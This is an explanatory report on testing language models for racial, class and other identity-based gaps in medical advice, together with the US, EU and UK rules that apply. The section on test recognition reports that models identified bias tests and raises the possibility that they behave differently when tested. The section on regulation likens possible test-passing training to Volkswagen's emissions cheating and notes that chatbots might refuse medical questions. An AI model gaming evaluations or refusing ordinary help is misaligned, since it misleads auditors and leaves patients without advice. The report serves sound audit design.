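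| Irrelevant detail | A 58-year-old stamp collector | The effect of adding any detail at all |

If adding that a patient collects stamps changes the advice as much as adding that the patient is Black, the model is probably reacting to the extra words and not to race. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a hobby or a neighbourhood as the irrelevant detail when they tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage.

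A test needs several wordings of each cue, because Tonneau and colleagues found that the direction of a racial gap can depend on the wording. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. According to Sheringham and colleagues, methodologists typically recommend at least five representations of each factor when clinicians read several cases. That seems a sensible minimum for models too.

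Every case should be tested with every label. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the Black and white names appeared on different applications. When the researchers reran that part with reworded instructions, the new wording seemed to reverse the racial gap. The apparent effect shrank from −0.32 to −0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

### Repeating identical prompts

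The hospital also has to run each version of the prompt several times, unchanged, to measure how often the advice varies by chance. If identical prompts produce different advice 6% of the time, and prompts that differ in the patient's race do so 8% of the time, only about two percentage points can be attributed to the patient's stated race.

Those two points are easy to misread. Let p be the probability that the model recommends emergency care for the white patient in a given case, and q the probability for the Black patient. If the hospital runs each version once, the answers differ with probability

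p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

Half the term in square brackets is the average noise floor of the two versions. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the label therefore adds only the square of its effect to this floor. An excess of 0.02 could mean that the label shifts the probability by 14 points in every case (0.14² is about 0.02), or that it completely reverses the answer in 2% of cases and does nothing in the others.

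The square also makes modest effects very hard to detect. A label that shifts a probability by 10 points adds one point to the rate of changed answers. If the hospital measured the noise floor on white patients alone, the rate of changed answers could even fall below it. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, answers to identical prompts about the white patient differ 42% of the time, while answers to prompts about the two patients differ 38% of the time. So a rate of changed answers at or below the noise floor is not evidence that the model treats patients alike.

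The hospital should therefore base its main result on how often the model recommends emergency care for each group, which also shows the direction of the gap. It should still look at each type of case separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in the average.

Noise floors vary too much to reuse one from someone else's test. Across six models, Bellibatlu and colleagues found floors from 2.5% to 23.7%, with no clear relation to the model's size or developer. Their estimate for one model was 13.6% with four cases and 8.7% with 16.

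In one pilot, labelling the patient a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 answers, only one more than the number that changed between two prompts meant to be identical. Those two prompts differed slightly because the model had declined one request and the researchers had reworded it for one version only. Anyone who rewords a prompt partway through a test should rerun every version with the new wording.

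Some systems accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, and using the same seed for both patients can spoil the comparison. When every prompt had its own seed, Gemma 3 changed its opioid decision about as often between different patients as between identical prompts (the noise floor). When Young and Matthews used the same seed for both patients, the rate for different patients fell from 19.3% to 5.7%, well below the noise floor, which wrongly suggests that changing the patient made the model more consistent.

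Lowering the temperature to reduce noise is a poor solution unless the chatbot ordinarily runs at that temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. It also may not work. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no disagreement at a temperature of 0 in three of four models on their own computer, but a model they reached through a commercial service still gave contradictory answers 2.3% of the time.

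### Scoring the answers

To find out which patients got the better advice, the hospital needs clinicians to decide in advance which answers are acceptable for each case, without knowing the patient's stated race, sex or class. They can accept a range of answers where competent doctors would disagree.

The right answers should vary from case to case. In all 50 Q-Pain cases, the clinical expert chose to offer an opioid at the lower of two doses, so a model that ignored the case and always gave that answer would get a perfect score. The hospital's test should include some patients who should go to the emergency department and some who should not, and the hospital should count the two kinds of error separately for each demographic group.

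A model can match the reference answers and still give poor advice if the guidelines behind those answers recommend too little treatment for everyone, or if the clinicians who apply the guidelines undertreat everyone. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that published guidelines come from the same health system whose disparities prompted the test.

The hospital should report the rate for each group, such as 62% of Black patients and 65% of white patients, and the difference between the rates, with a confidence interval. An odds ratio alone could be misread in the same way as the one from the 1999 catheterization experiment.

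### Why a million outputs are not a million observations

The largest audits collect many answers to each case. Omar and colleagues, for example, collected more than 1.7 million outputs from 1,000 emergency cases. If a case describes crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm, the model will probably recommend emergency care every time, so the thousandth answer adds almost no information to the first.

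Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when someone counts repeated measurements of one thing as independent observations. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural values, gives the standard formula for the damage:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of outputs per case and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same case. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent observations they are worth. Take a million outputs from 1,000 cases, so that m is 1,000:

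| Correlation within a case | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 101 | about 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 501 | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who treated the outputs as independent would report a standard error about 22 times too small, so trivial differences would look certain. The problem also occurs in tests of ordinary size. Miller found that the correct standard errors for a reading test with several questions about each passage were three times as large as those calculated as if the questions were independent.

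The solution is to analyse the results by case. For each case, the hospital averages the repeated answers about the Black patient, does the same for the white patient, and subtracts one average from the other. It calculates the standard error from how much these differences vary across cases. The subtraction removes the effect of how serious each case is, so ρ now depends on how much the label's effect varies from one case to another.

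The same reasoning applies to claims about language models in general. For such claims, an audit of nine models has only nine observations, however many answers each model gives. *GYROval* warns that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time may give one 8% to 12% of the time.

### How many cases to write

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For the hospital's comparison it becomes

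n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + F/k) / D².

D is the smallest gap the hospital wants to detect, F is the noise floor averaged over the two versions, k is the number of times it runs each version, and V is the variance of the label's effect across cases. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size D.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a gap of three percentage points. In the earlier example, the noise floor was 0.06 and the squared effect averaged 0.02, so V is 0.02 − 0.03², or about 0.019. The formula then gives:

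| Runs of each version | Cases needed | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 690 | 1,380 |
| 5 | about 270 | 2,700 |
| 10 | about 220 | 4,400 |
| Unlimited | about 170 | – |

Running each case several times is worthwhile because an output costs a fraction of a cent, while a good case takes up a clinician's time. But runs beyond about ten add little, and no number of runs will make 50 cases enough. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference between two models requires 969 questions. The hospital needs fewer cases because one model's answers to two versions of a case are usually more similar than two models' answers to the same question.

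Testing clinicians takes far more participants. An experiment that showed each doctor only one version would need about 4,300 doctors per version to detect the same gap, if the doctors recommended emergency care for about half the patients.

### Testing many labels at once

A test with 32 labels, four questions and nine models makes 32 × 4 × 9 = 1,152 comparisons. If no label had any effect, about 58 of them would have P values below 0.05. The number could be well above or below 58, because comparisons that share the same control answers tend to produce false positives together.

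The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here a result would count as significant only if P were below 0.05/1,152, or about 0.00004. This protects well against false alarms, but the hospital would need about three times as many cases to detect the same gap. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real effects.

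The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below a chosen level, such as 5%. The analyst sorts the P values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

P ≤ 0.05 × rank / 1,152.

That result and all those ranked above it count as findings. If 100 results qualify, the threshold is 0.0043, about a hundred times as high as Bonferroni's. In Young and Matthews's pain experiment, 25 comparisons had P values below 0.05, but none qualified as a finding under this procedure.

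The hospital has to apply whichever correction it chooses to every comparison it made, not just those it wants to publish. It can avoid most of the resulting loss of statistical power by naming one main comparison in advance, such as emergency referrals for Black and white patients, and treating the rest as exploratory.

### Showing that a difference is small

If the test finds no significant gap, the hospital still cannot say that the model treats the two groups alike. For that it needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that there is an important gap. The hospital chooses a margin, the largest gap it would regard as unimportant, and can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls inside that margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because there are two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

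Suppose the margin is three points in either direction and the measured gap is one point:

| Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 points | No gap larger than the margin |
| 2 points | −2.3 to 4.3 points | Undecided |

Neither gap is statistically significant, so an ordinary test would report the same "no difference" for both.

The conclusion depends on the margin, so the hospital should set it before the test, on clinical grounds. If the chatbot advises 100,000 people a year from each group, a gap of three percentage points means 3,000 people in one group get different advice. Young and Matthews first used a margin of one point for pain ratings, half of the change that researchers consider clinically important in patients with chronic pain. They thought this was generous and also reported results for tighter margins. The choice of margin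 mattered most for opioids. Of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid on the Q-Pain cases, 229 passed at a margin of 10 percentage points, but only 170 passed at five.

When a model gives nearly every patient the same answer, as many models did when asked about opioids in the Q-Pain cases, equivalence between patient groups is easy to show but means little.

Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 of a position, the size of a penalty that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty that large for Black applicants. For medical triage, their data were compatible with a penalty of up to 0.232 of a position, so the lack of a significant gap is much weaker evidence against a penalty.

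They also planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check that their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller gap included zero. A hospital can run the same check by changing a known share of the model's answers about Black patients before analyzing them.

### Whether the model recognises the test

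Even when each conversation contains only one version of a case, the model may recognise the prompt as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by showing each model, in a separate session, a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for.

Some requests asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names. When the models could answer in their own words, they described these requests as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. In both cases, the models ranked all four applicants equally every time.

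The researchers then disguised the test by varying the quality of the applications, with strong and weak ones equally common in each racial group. The models mentioned a fairness test in only 2% of their answers. With a multiple-choice question, the figure was 70%, but it was 74% for disguised requests that contained no racial contrast, so the list of options had apparently suggested the answer.

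This evidence doesn't prove that recognizing a test changes a model's advice. The models may have tied the identical applications because they were identical and the instructions allowed ties. A model's later answers also may not reliably show what affected its first one. But the possibility is serious enough that a test should account for it, since the doctors who knew something about the purpose of the thrombolysis experiment answered differently from their colleagues.

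A hospital testing a model can describe one patient in each conversation and include race among the other details of an ordinary message. Afterwards, it can show the model a sample of the prompts, including some that do not mention race, and ask an open-ended question about the purpose of each. If advice differs more by race in the prompts that the model does not identify as tests, the hospital should give those results more weight.

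### Retesting after updates

A test result applies only to the model version and settings tested. Companies can change a model without changing its name, and Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend measuring the noise floor again whenever this may have happened. In one of their tests, a commercial service reported 48 different system configurations over 400 requests.

An update to the model in the middle of a test could create a false gap if the hospital ran all the versions with white patients first and all those with Black patients later. The hospital can guard against this by running the versions in random order and recording the time of each request.

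Repeating the whole test of 4,400 outputs would cost about $2 at the average price Young and Matthews paid, though the largest models are more expensive. The hospital should keep some cases private and replace them periodically, because a developer could train a later model on published ones. It should also test the finished product, since instructions, safety filters and links to medical records can change the advice.

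### Existing tools

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), by Google researchers, is the best-known set of materials for this kind of testing. It provides 4,619 examples in seven collections, along with forms for people who rate a model's answers. For counterfactual pairs, raters record whether the ideal answers should differ, so they can separate warranted differences from bias. Because the answers are free text, raters can also catch problems that a multiple-choice test misses, such as a stereotype or a failure to correct a prejudiced question.

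The toolbox's results depend heavily on who rates the answers. Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of one set of pairs and health equity experts in 18.3%, and agreement within each group was modest at best. Raters also missed clear errors. When Google's Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white people differ in skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. The study had no reference answers to check the ratings against. It also used only one response to each question, so it could not measure how much responses vary by chance.

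*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) adapted these forms for patients with serious illnesses. Three palliative care physicians rated GPT-4o's answers to 84 pairs of questions for bias and reported it in 26% of their ratings. In one pair, the model recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient who were dying in pain, but suggested discussing fears of addiction only with the Hispanic patient.

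The researchers generated every answer three more times and measured how similar the texts were, but the physicians rated only the original answers. The ratings therefore don't show how often physicians would report bias when answers differ only by chance. One way to measure this would be to give raters two answers to the same question, present them as answers about different patients, and count how often the raters report bias.

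HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is stronger on reference answers because physicians wrote specific scoring criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations. But the conversations do not come in pairs that differ only in the patient's identity, so a model could score well overall and still give one group worse advice.

*evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects for multiple comparisons, adjusts standard errors for clustering and calculates sample sizes, but the software includes no medical cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues released FairMedAgent, which measures the noise floor separately for each decision a model makes but still lacks reliable reference answers. A geriatrician has reviewed four draft sets of these answers, but two of the sets were outside her specialty, and the researchers do not treat her review as final.

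## Rules that apply to medical models whose advice varies with identity

Two kinds of law matter most when a medical model's advice changes with the patient's identity. Anti-discrimination law protects people with certain attributes from unfair treatment by certain organisations, such as hospitals. Medical device law requires certain products to be safe and effective for the people they are meant for. Both have gaps, and a general chatbot can fall outside both.

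Suppose an American emergency department uses a language model to suggest how urgently staff should see each patient. The model rates 85% of patients correctly, but only 80% when the same notes add that the patient is homeless. A general chatbot that people use at home has the same fault. Homelessness doesn't change the right answer in these cases, so the difference in accuracy is unwarranted.

### The American rule on decision support tools

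Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule that prohibits discrimination through the use of tools that support clinical decisions (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The rule also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

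HHS confirmed that the definition of a tool includes AI, paper flowcharts and the software insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes billing or scheduling software that has no bearing on clinical decisions.

The rule applies to organisations that receive HHS funding, which include most hospitals and many insurers and clinics. It applies to a software developer only if the developer receives such funding, and selling software to the government under a procurement contract does not count. The hospital is therefore responsible for how it uses the triage tool, even if another company built it. During the consultation, some people asked HHS to make developers strictly liable and others asked it to protect hospitals that used a tool as its maker intended, but HHS did neither.

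A federally funded clinic has to follow the rule when one of its doctors uses a general chatbot to help decide on a treatment, but the company behind the chatbot is not bound just because patients ask the chatbot about their health.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

HHS judges each case separately. It may consider the organisation's size and resources, whether the hospital has customised the tool, what the developer disclosed and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. It expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice.

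If a hospital has reason to think a tool uses race or another protected attribute, or should know that it could discriminate, HHS expects the hospital to check public sources or ask the developer. The hospital doesn't have to obtain the model's training data. HHS lists medical journals, professional associations and news reports of reliable studies among the places a hospital might learn of a problem. A published audit of a language model could therefore make it harder for a hospital to claim it didn't know the model could discriminate.

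The duty to identify risky tools suits an equation with a short list of inputs better than a language model that reads a whole medical record. If the record gives the patient's race, the safest assumption is that the duty applies. A hospital's duty is less clear for cues such as names. HHS does not require hospitals to find every tool that measures a protected attribute indirectly, though it tells them to be careful with tools known to do so.

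No part of the rule requires a counterfactual test. HHS's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, comes closest to asking for one. It suggests, but does not require, that staff check whether a tool's output varies with its measurements of race, sex, age or disability, including before the hospital starts using the tool. Its other optional steps include auditing tools in real use, training staff to override them and telling patients about risky ones.

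The rule allows warranted differences. HHS says a hospital may be able to justify a tool's use of age by showing that age is clinically relevant, but that the department will scrutinize the use of race more closely.

HHS can investigate complaints or open its own reviews, and if a hospital refuses to comply, HHS can start the process of cutting off its funding. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HHS investigations led six states to revise their plans for rationing care. But patients will rarely know that they have grounds to complain about a language model. HHS decided not to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use, because the tools change often and notices cost money. Even a patient who knew which tool was used could not see what it would have recommended for someone else.

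### Which patients the law protects

Some of the largest effects in the experiments that labelled patients came from labels for homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity. Section 1557 protects patients from discrimination on these grounds less securely than on race and sex, or not at all.

| Cue | Protection under Section 1557 and its rules |
|---|---|
| Race, sex, age or disability | Yes |
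| Writing that suggests a foreign first language | Probably, because "national origin" includes linguistic characteristics |
| Sexual orientation | Yes, under the 2024 definition of sex discrimination |
| Gender identity | No longer in the rules |
| Homelessness, income or schooling | No |

A federal court in Mississippi removed the protections for gender identity in October 2025. The other provisions, including the rule on decision support tools, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

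A homeless patient could try to rely on the protected attribute of disability, since its legal definition includes people whom others regard as having an impairment. If a tool sent homeless patients for psychiatric assessments because it treated them as mentally ill, a lawyer might argue that this was disability discrimination. The argument is weaker for the triage tool, which simply makes more mistakes about homeless patients.

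One could also argue that homelessness is a proxy for race. HHS describes proxy discrimination as using criteria so closely tied to a group that the effect is the same as naming the group. One commenter on the rule gave the example of an insurer that restricts dialysis, a treatment used almost entirely by people with kidney failure. Homelessness is much less closely tied to race. Black people are far overrepresented among homeless Americans but make up only about a third of them.

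### Intentional discrimination and unequal effects

A practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but harms one group more than others. For decades, federal agencies treated some of these practices as violations of Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS did the same in July 2026. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination.

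The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. As LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, people with such claims now have effectively no remedy under that law. HHS changed only its Title VI regulations, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how far HHS would still act against unintended racial effects in health care.

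This makes counterfactual tests more useful as legal evidence. Unlike hospital records, a counterfactual test can show that the word "Black" itself lowered a patient's priority, which looks much more like treating people differently because of race. It does not show that anyone at the hospital intended this, but a hospital that saw the result and kept using the tool unchanged would find its decision harder to defend.

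The law gives hospitals a reason not to test, because a test creates evidence that someone could use against them. The duty to make reasonable efforts only partly offsets this. One solution would be to give hospitals some legal protection when they test a tool, report what they find and promptly fix any problems. The protection would have to end if a hospital found a problem and did nothing, because otherwise it could keep using a faulty tool and still be protected.

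### Regulated devices and exempt software

Device law is more promising for the homeless patient because it does not depend on a list of protected attributes. In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then requires the maker to ensure it is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. An emergency triage tool is meant for everyone who comes to an emergency department, including homeless people.

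Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information and must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. On January 6, 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets these conditions, replacing a 2022 version, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

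Under its new, more permissive guidance, the FDA intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define that phrase. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the policy covers some generative AI if clinicians can understand and verify the logic and data behind a recommendation. The FDA still oversees software that replaces clinical judgement or influences urgent care.

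According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from data such as blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt from device regulation. It becomes a regulated device if it predicts an imminent event or uses unvalidated inputs. The triage tool would therefore probably count as a device, while a tool that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor on an ordinary ward might not.

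Clinician review of a model's reasoning is a weak safeguard against the effects of identity, because the model's explanation may omit them, as in the drug-safety experiment. The clinician also sees advice for only one version of the patient. Comparing advice for two versions that differ only in identity could reveal more. Suppose a tool recommends only a heart tracing for a housed man and only an antacid for an otherwise identical homeless man. If housing is irrelevant to the decision, these cannot both be the only appropriate option, so the tool should not benefit from the FDA's new policy.

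The exemption does not cover advice given directly to patients, but a general chatbot may not need it. A company can argue that its chatbot provides general information and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people use it for those purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false advertising, so a company would take a risk by promising equally accurate advice for everyone, but it could avoid that risk without testing anything if it made no such promise.

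### Disclosure by software makers

A 2024 rule, HTI-1, requires makers of certified health record software to tell users about the decision tools they supply with it, including whether a tool uses attributes such as race or sex. For predictive tools, makers must also publish a summary of how they manage risks.

HHS designed this rule to work alongside Section 1557 by requiring disclosures that hospitals could use to identify risky tools. But in December 2025 the department proposed removing much of the required information about AI tools, which would leave hospitals more dependent on what developers chose to tell them. The rule also does not cover chatbots unrelated to certified software.

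A hospital needs to know how a language model's advice changes with a patient's race or housing status, and the disclosures were not designed to show this. A hospital learns almost nothing from a statement that the model can read these details, since the model can read everything in the notes.

### State laws

States can add their own protections, and their approaches differ. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those about health care. It covered unlawful disparate impact as well as different treatment. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect. A Texas law in effect since January 2026 prohibits using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

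California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. Patients would not learn from this notice whether the message contains errors.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act is better suited to the triage tool. It classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Makers of these systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health or safety, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Because a risk to health is enough, this duty covers bias against the homeless patient even if the patient belongs to no protected group. Where appropriate, makers must also tell users how well the system performs for particular groups.

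However, the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the main safeguard is the Medical Device Regulation, which requires an independent assessment of most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker must provide clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks and keep monitoring the product after release. A counterfactual test would be useful evidence, but neither law requires one.

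As in the United States, software is a medical device in the EU only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so the device rules may not cover a general chatbot. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they built them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks. These duties do not include measuring how accurate a model's medical advice is for each group of patients.

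The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, treats intended purpose similarly. It has written that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medical use probably is one. British anti-discrimination law still covers unequal effects, unlike Title VI after the recent changes, so a hospital whose tool puts one racial group at a disadvantage has to show that using it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. But the law does not protect people on the basis of homelessness or class.

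The table applies these rules to the two products.

| Rules | Hospital triage tool | General chatbot used at home |
|---|---|---|
| US anti-discrimination law | The hospital must look for risks, but homelessness is not a protected attribute | Section 1557 usually does not apply |
| US device law | The maker is responsible for safety and effectiveness, and lower accuracy for homeless patients would be relevant | Probably does not apply without a medical purpose |
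| EU law | The maker needs clinical evidence now and must check for harmful biases once the AI Act's duties begin | No duty to test medical advice by patient group |
| UK law | The maker must show that the device is safe, but equality law does not cover homelessness | Device rules are unlikely to apply without medical claims |

None of these rules specifically requires anyone to test a model on the same cases with and without the word "homeless". Regulators could close this gap in several ways.

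### Requiring a counterfactual test

A regulator could require developers to run a standard set of counterfactual pairs before releasing a medical model. The test is cheap to run and needs no personal data, because the patients are invented.

One objection is that developers would train their models to pass. Volkswagen equipped its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model might similarly learn to ignore identity in tidy exam-style cases but not in a patient's rambling message. The regulator could make this harder by keeping its cases secret and testing without warning.

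Warranted differences in advice are a harder problem. If the test rewarded identical answers, a model would lose marks for telling a homeless man with diabetes how to store insulin without a refrigerator. Clinicians would have to decide beforehand which answers are acceptable for each version of a case. They could start with decisions where they agree identity is irrelevant, such as how urgently to examine someone with chest pain. Results on contested uses of race would need to be reported separately, because a pass mark would force the regulator to take a side in an unresolved medical dispute.

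Testing would take much less work if hospitals shared a set of cases. If 500 hospitals each wrote 220 cases to test the same model, clinicians would have to write 110,000. A shared set would need only a few hundred at a time, plus replacements. The developer could run the main test, and a hospital that changed the model's instructions or connected the model to its own records could repeat part of it. This would also help small clinics, which don't have the staff or money for a full audit.

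### Setting a numerical limit

The regulator could go further and set the largest gap between groups that it will accept. Developers would know the standard they had to meet, and officials would have less room to excuse a poor result.

But the result can depend on the measure chosen. In 1978 American employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The 1999 catheterization experiment would not have triggered this warning, because doctors referred 79% of Black women and 91% of white men, a ratio of 0.87. Yet 21% of the Black women went without a referral, more than twice the white men's 9%. A limit in percentage points avoids this ambiguity, because the gap is 12 points either way. The right limit would still depend on the decision, since a three-point gap matters more for a suspected heart attack than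 for a choice between two similar skin creams.

A limit on the gap alone can also fail a better model and pass a worse one. With a limit of three points, the triage tool would fail because it is correct for 85% of patients without the label and 80% of patients with it. A model that was correct for 75% of each group would pass, although both groups would be worse off. Any limit on the gap should therefore come with a minimum accuracy for every group.

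Developers could get around a limit on differences in advice by running a test too small to detect them and reporting no significant difference. The regulator could prevent this by requiring an equivalence test, so that an inconclusive result counts as a failure.

HHS also objects more generally to judging organisations by group statistics. In July 2026 it argued that its old disparate-impact rules gave organisations an incentive to balance racial numbers for fear of enforcement. This is a reasonable concern about targets for how many patients of each race receive a treatment. It applies much less to a limit based on counterfactual pairs, because a model can meet that limit by giving the same advice to patients with the same medical facts.

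### Monitoring what happens to patients

Counterfactual tests miss harm that arises after the model gives its advice, for instance when doctors follow it more often for one group than another. To detect this, a hospital has to compare what happens to real patients in each group.

The difficulty is that many records lack the necessary information. Suppose the emergency department sees 20,000 patients a year, of whom 400 are homeless, but staff record this for only 200 of them. If the tool is wrong about 15% of patients in general, its error rate among those 200 would have a standard error of

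√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 2.5 points.

A year of monitoring would miss a real gap of five points about half the time. The hospital would also have to find out how urgent each case really was, and whether homeless patients' illnesses were harder to judge on arrival.

Recording more data could do harm. If the word "homeless" makes the tool less accurate, writing it in more patients' notes will cause more mistakes. The hospital would need to store housing status where its analysts could see it, and show it to the tool only when the decision called for it. Some patients will prefer not to say where they sleep. Hospitals would have to pool their results for small groups, so they would need to record identity and outcomes in the same way.

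### Relying on disclosure

The least demanding option is to make developers publish what they know about how their models' advice varies with identity, and let buyers decide. This costs little, and hospitals could use the information to choose better products. It also avoids setting a legal limit while researchers still disagree about how to measure the problem.

Disclosure works poorly if each developer picks its own test. One company might publish results for race, where gaps are often small, and leave out homelessness. Another might report averages in which opposite effects in different diseases cancel out. Hospitals could compare products only if developers had to run the same test and report accuracy for each label, with confidence intervals. That requirement would make testing mandatory but still let hospitals decide what to buy.

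Patients can do much less with the information. Someone with chest pain cannot look for an emergency department with a better model. A person at home could switch chatbots, but a warning that answers "may contain bias" would not help them choose one or judge whether the answer they got is wrong.

### Bringing general chatbots under the rules

These policies would not cover general chatbots if they applied only to products with a stated medical purpose. A legislature could instead base the duty on how people use a product, for instance by requiring a counterfactual test of any chatbot that answers more than a million health questions a week. Developers might object that people ask chatbots about everything, so regulators could demand similar tests for law, money and schoolwork. A high threshold would at least exempt small developers, and a shared test would cost a company such as OpenAI very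 little.

A badly designed rule might lead companies to make their chatbots refuse medical questions. That would hurt people with no doctor to ask, including many the rule was meant to protect. The test should therefore count an unhelpful refusal as a failure and check whether the chatbot refuses some groups more often than others.
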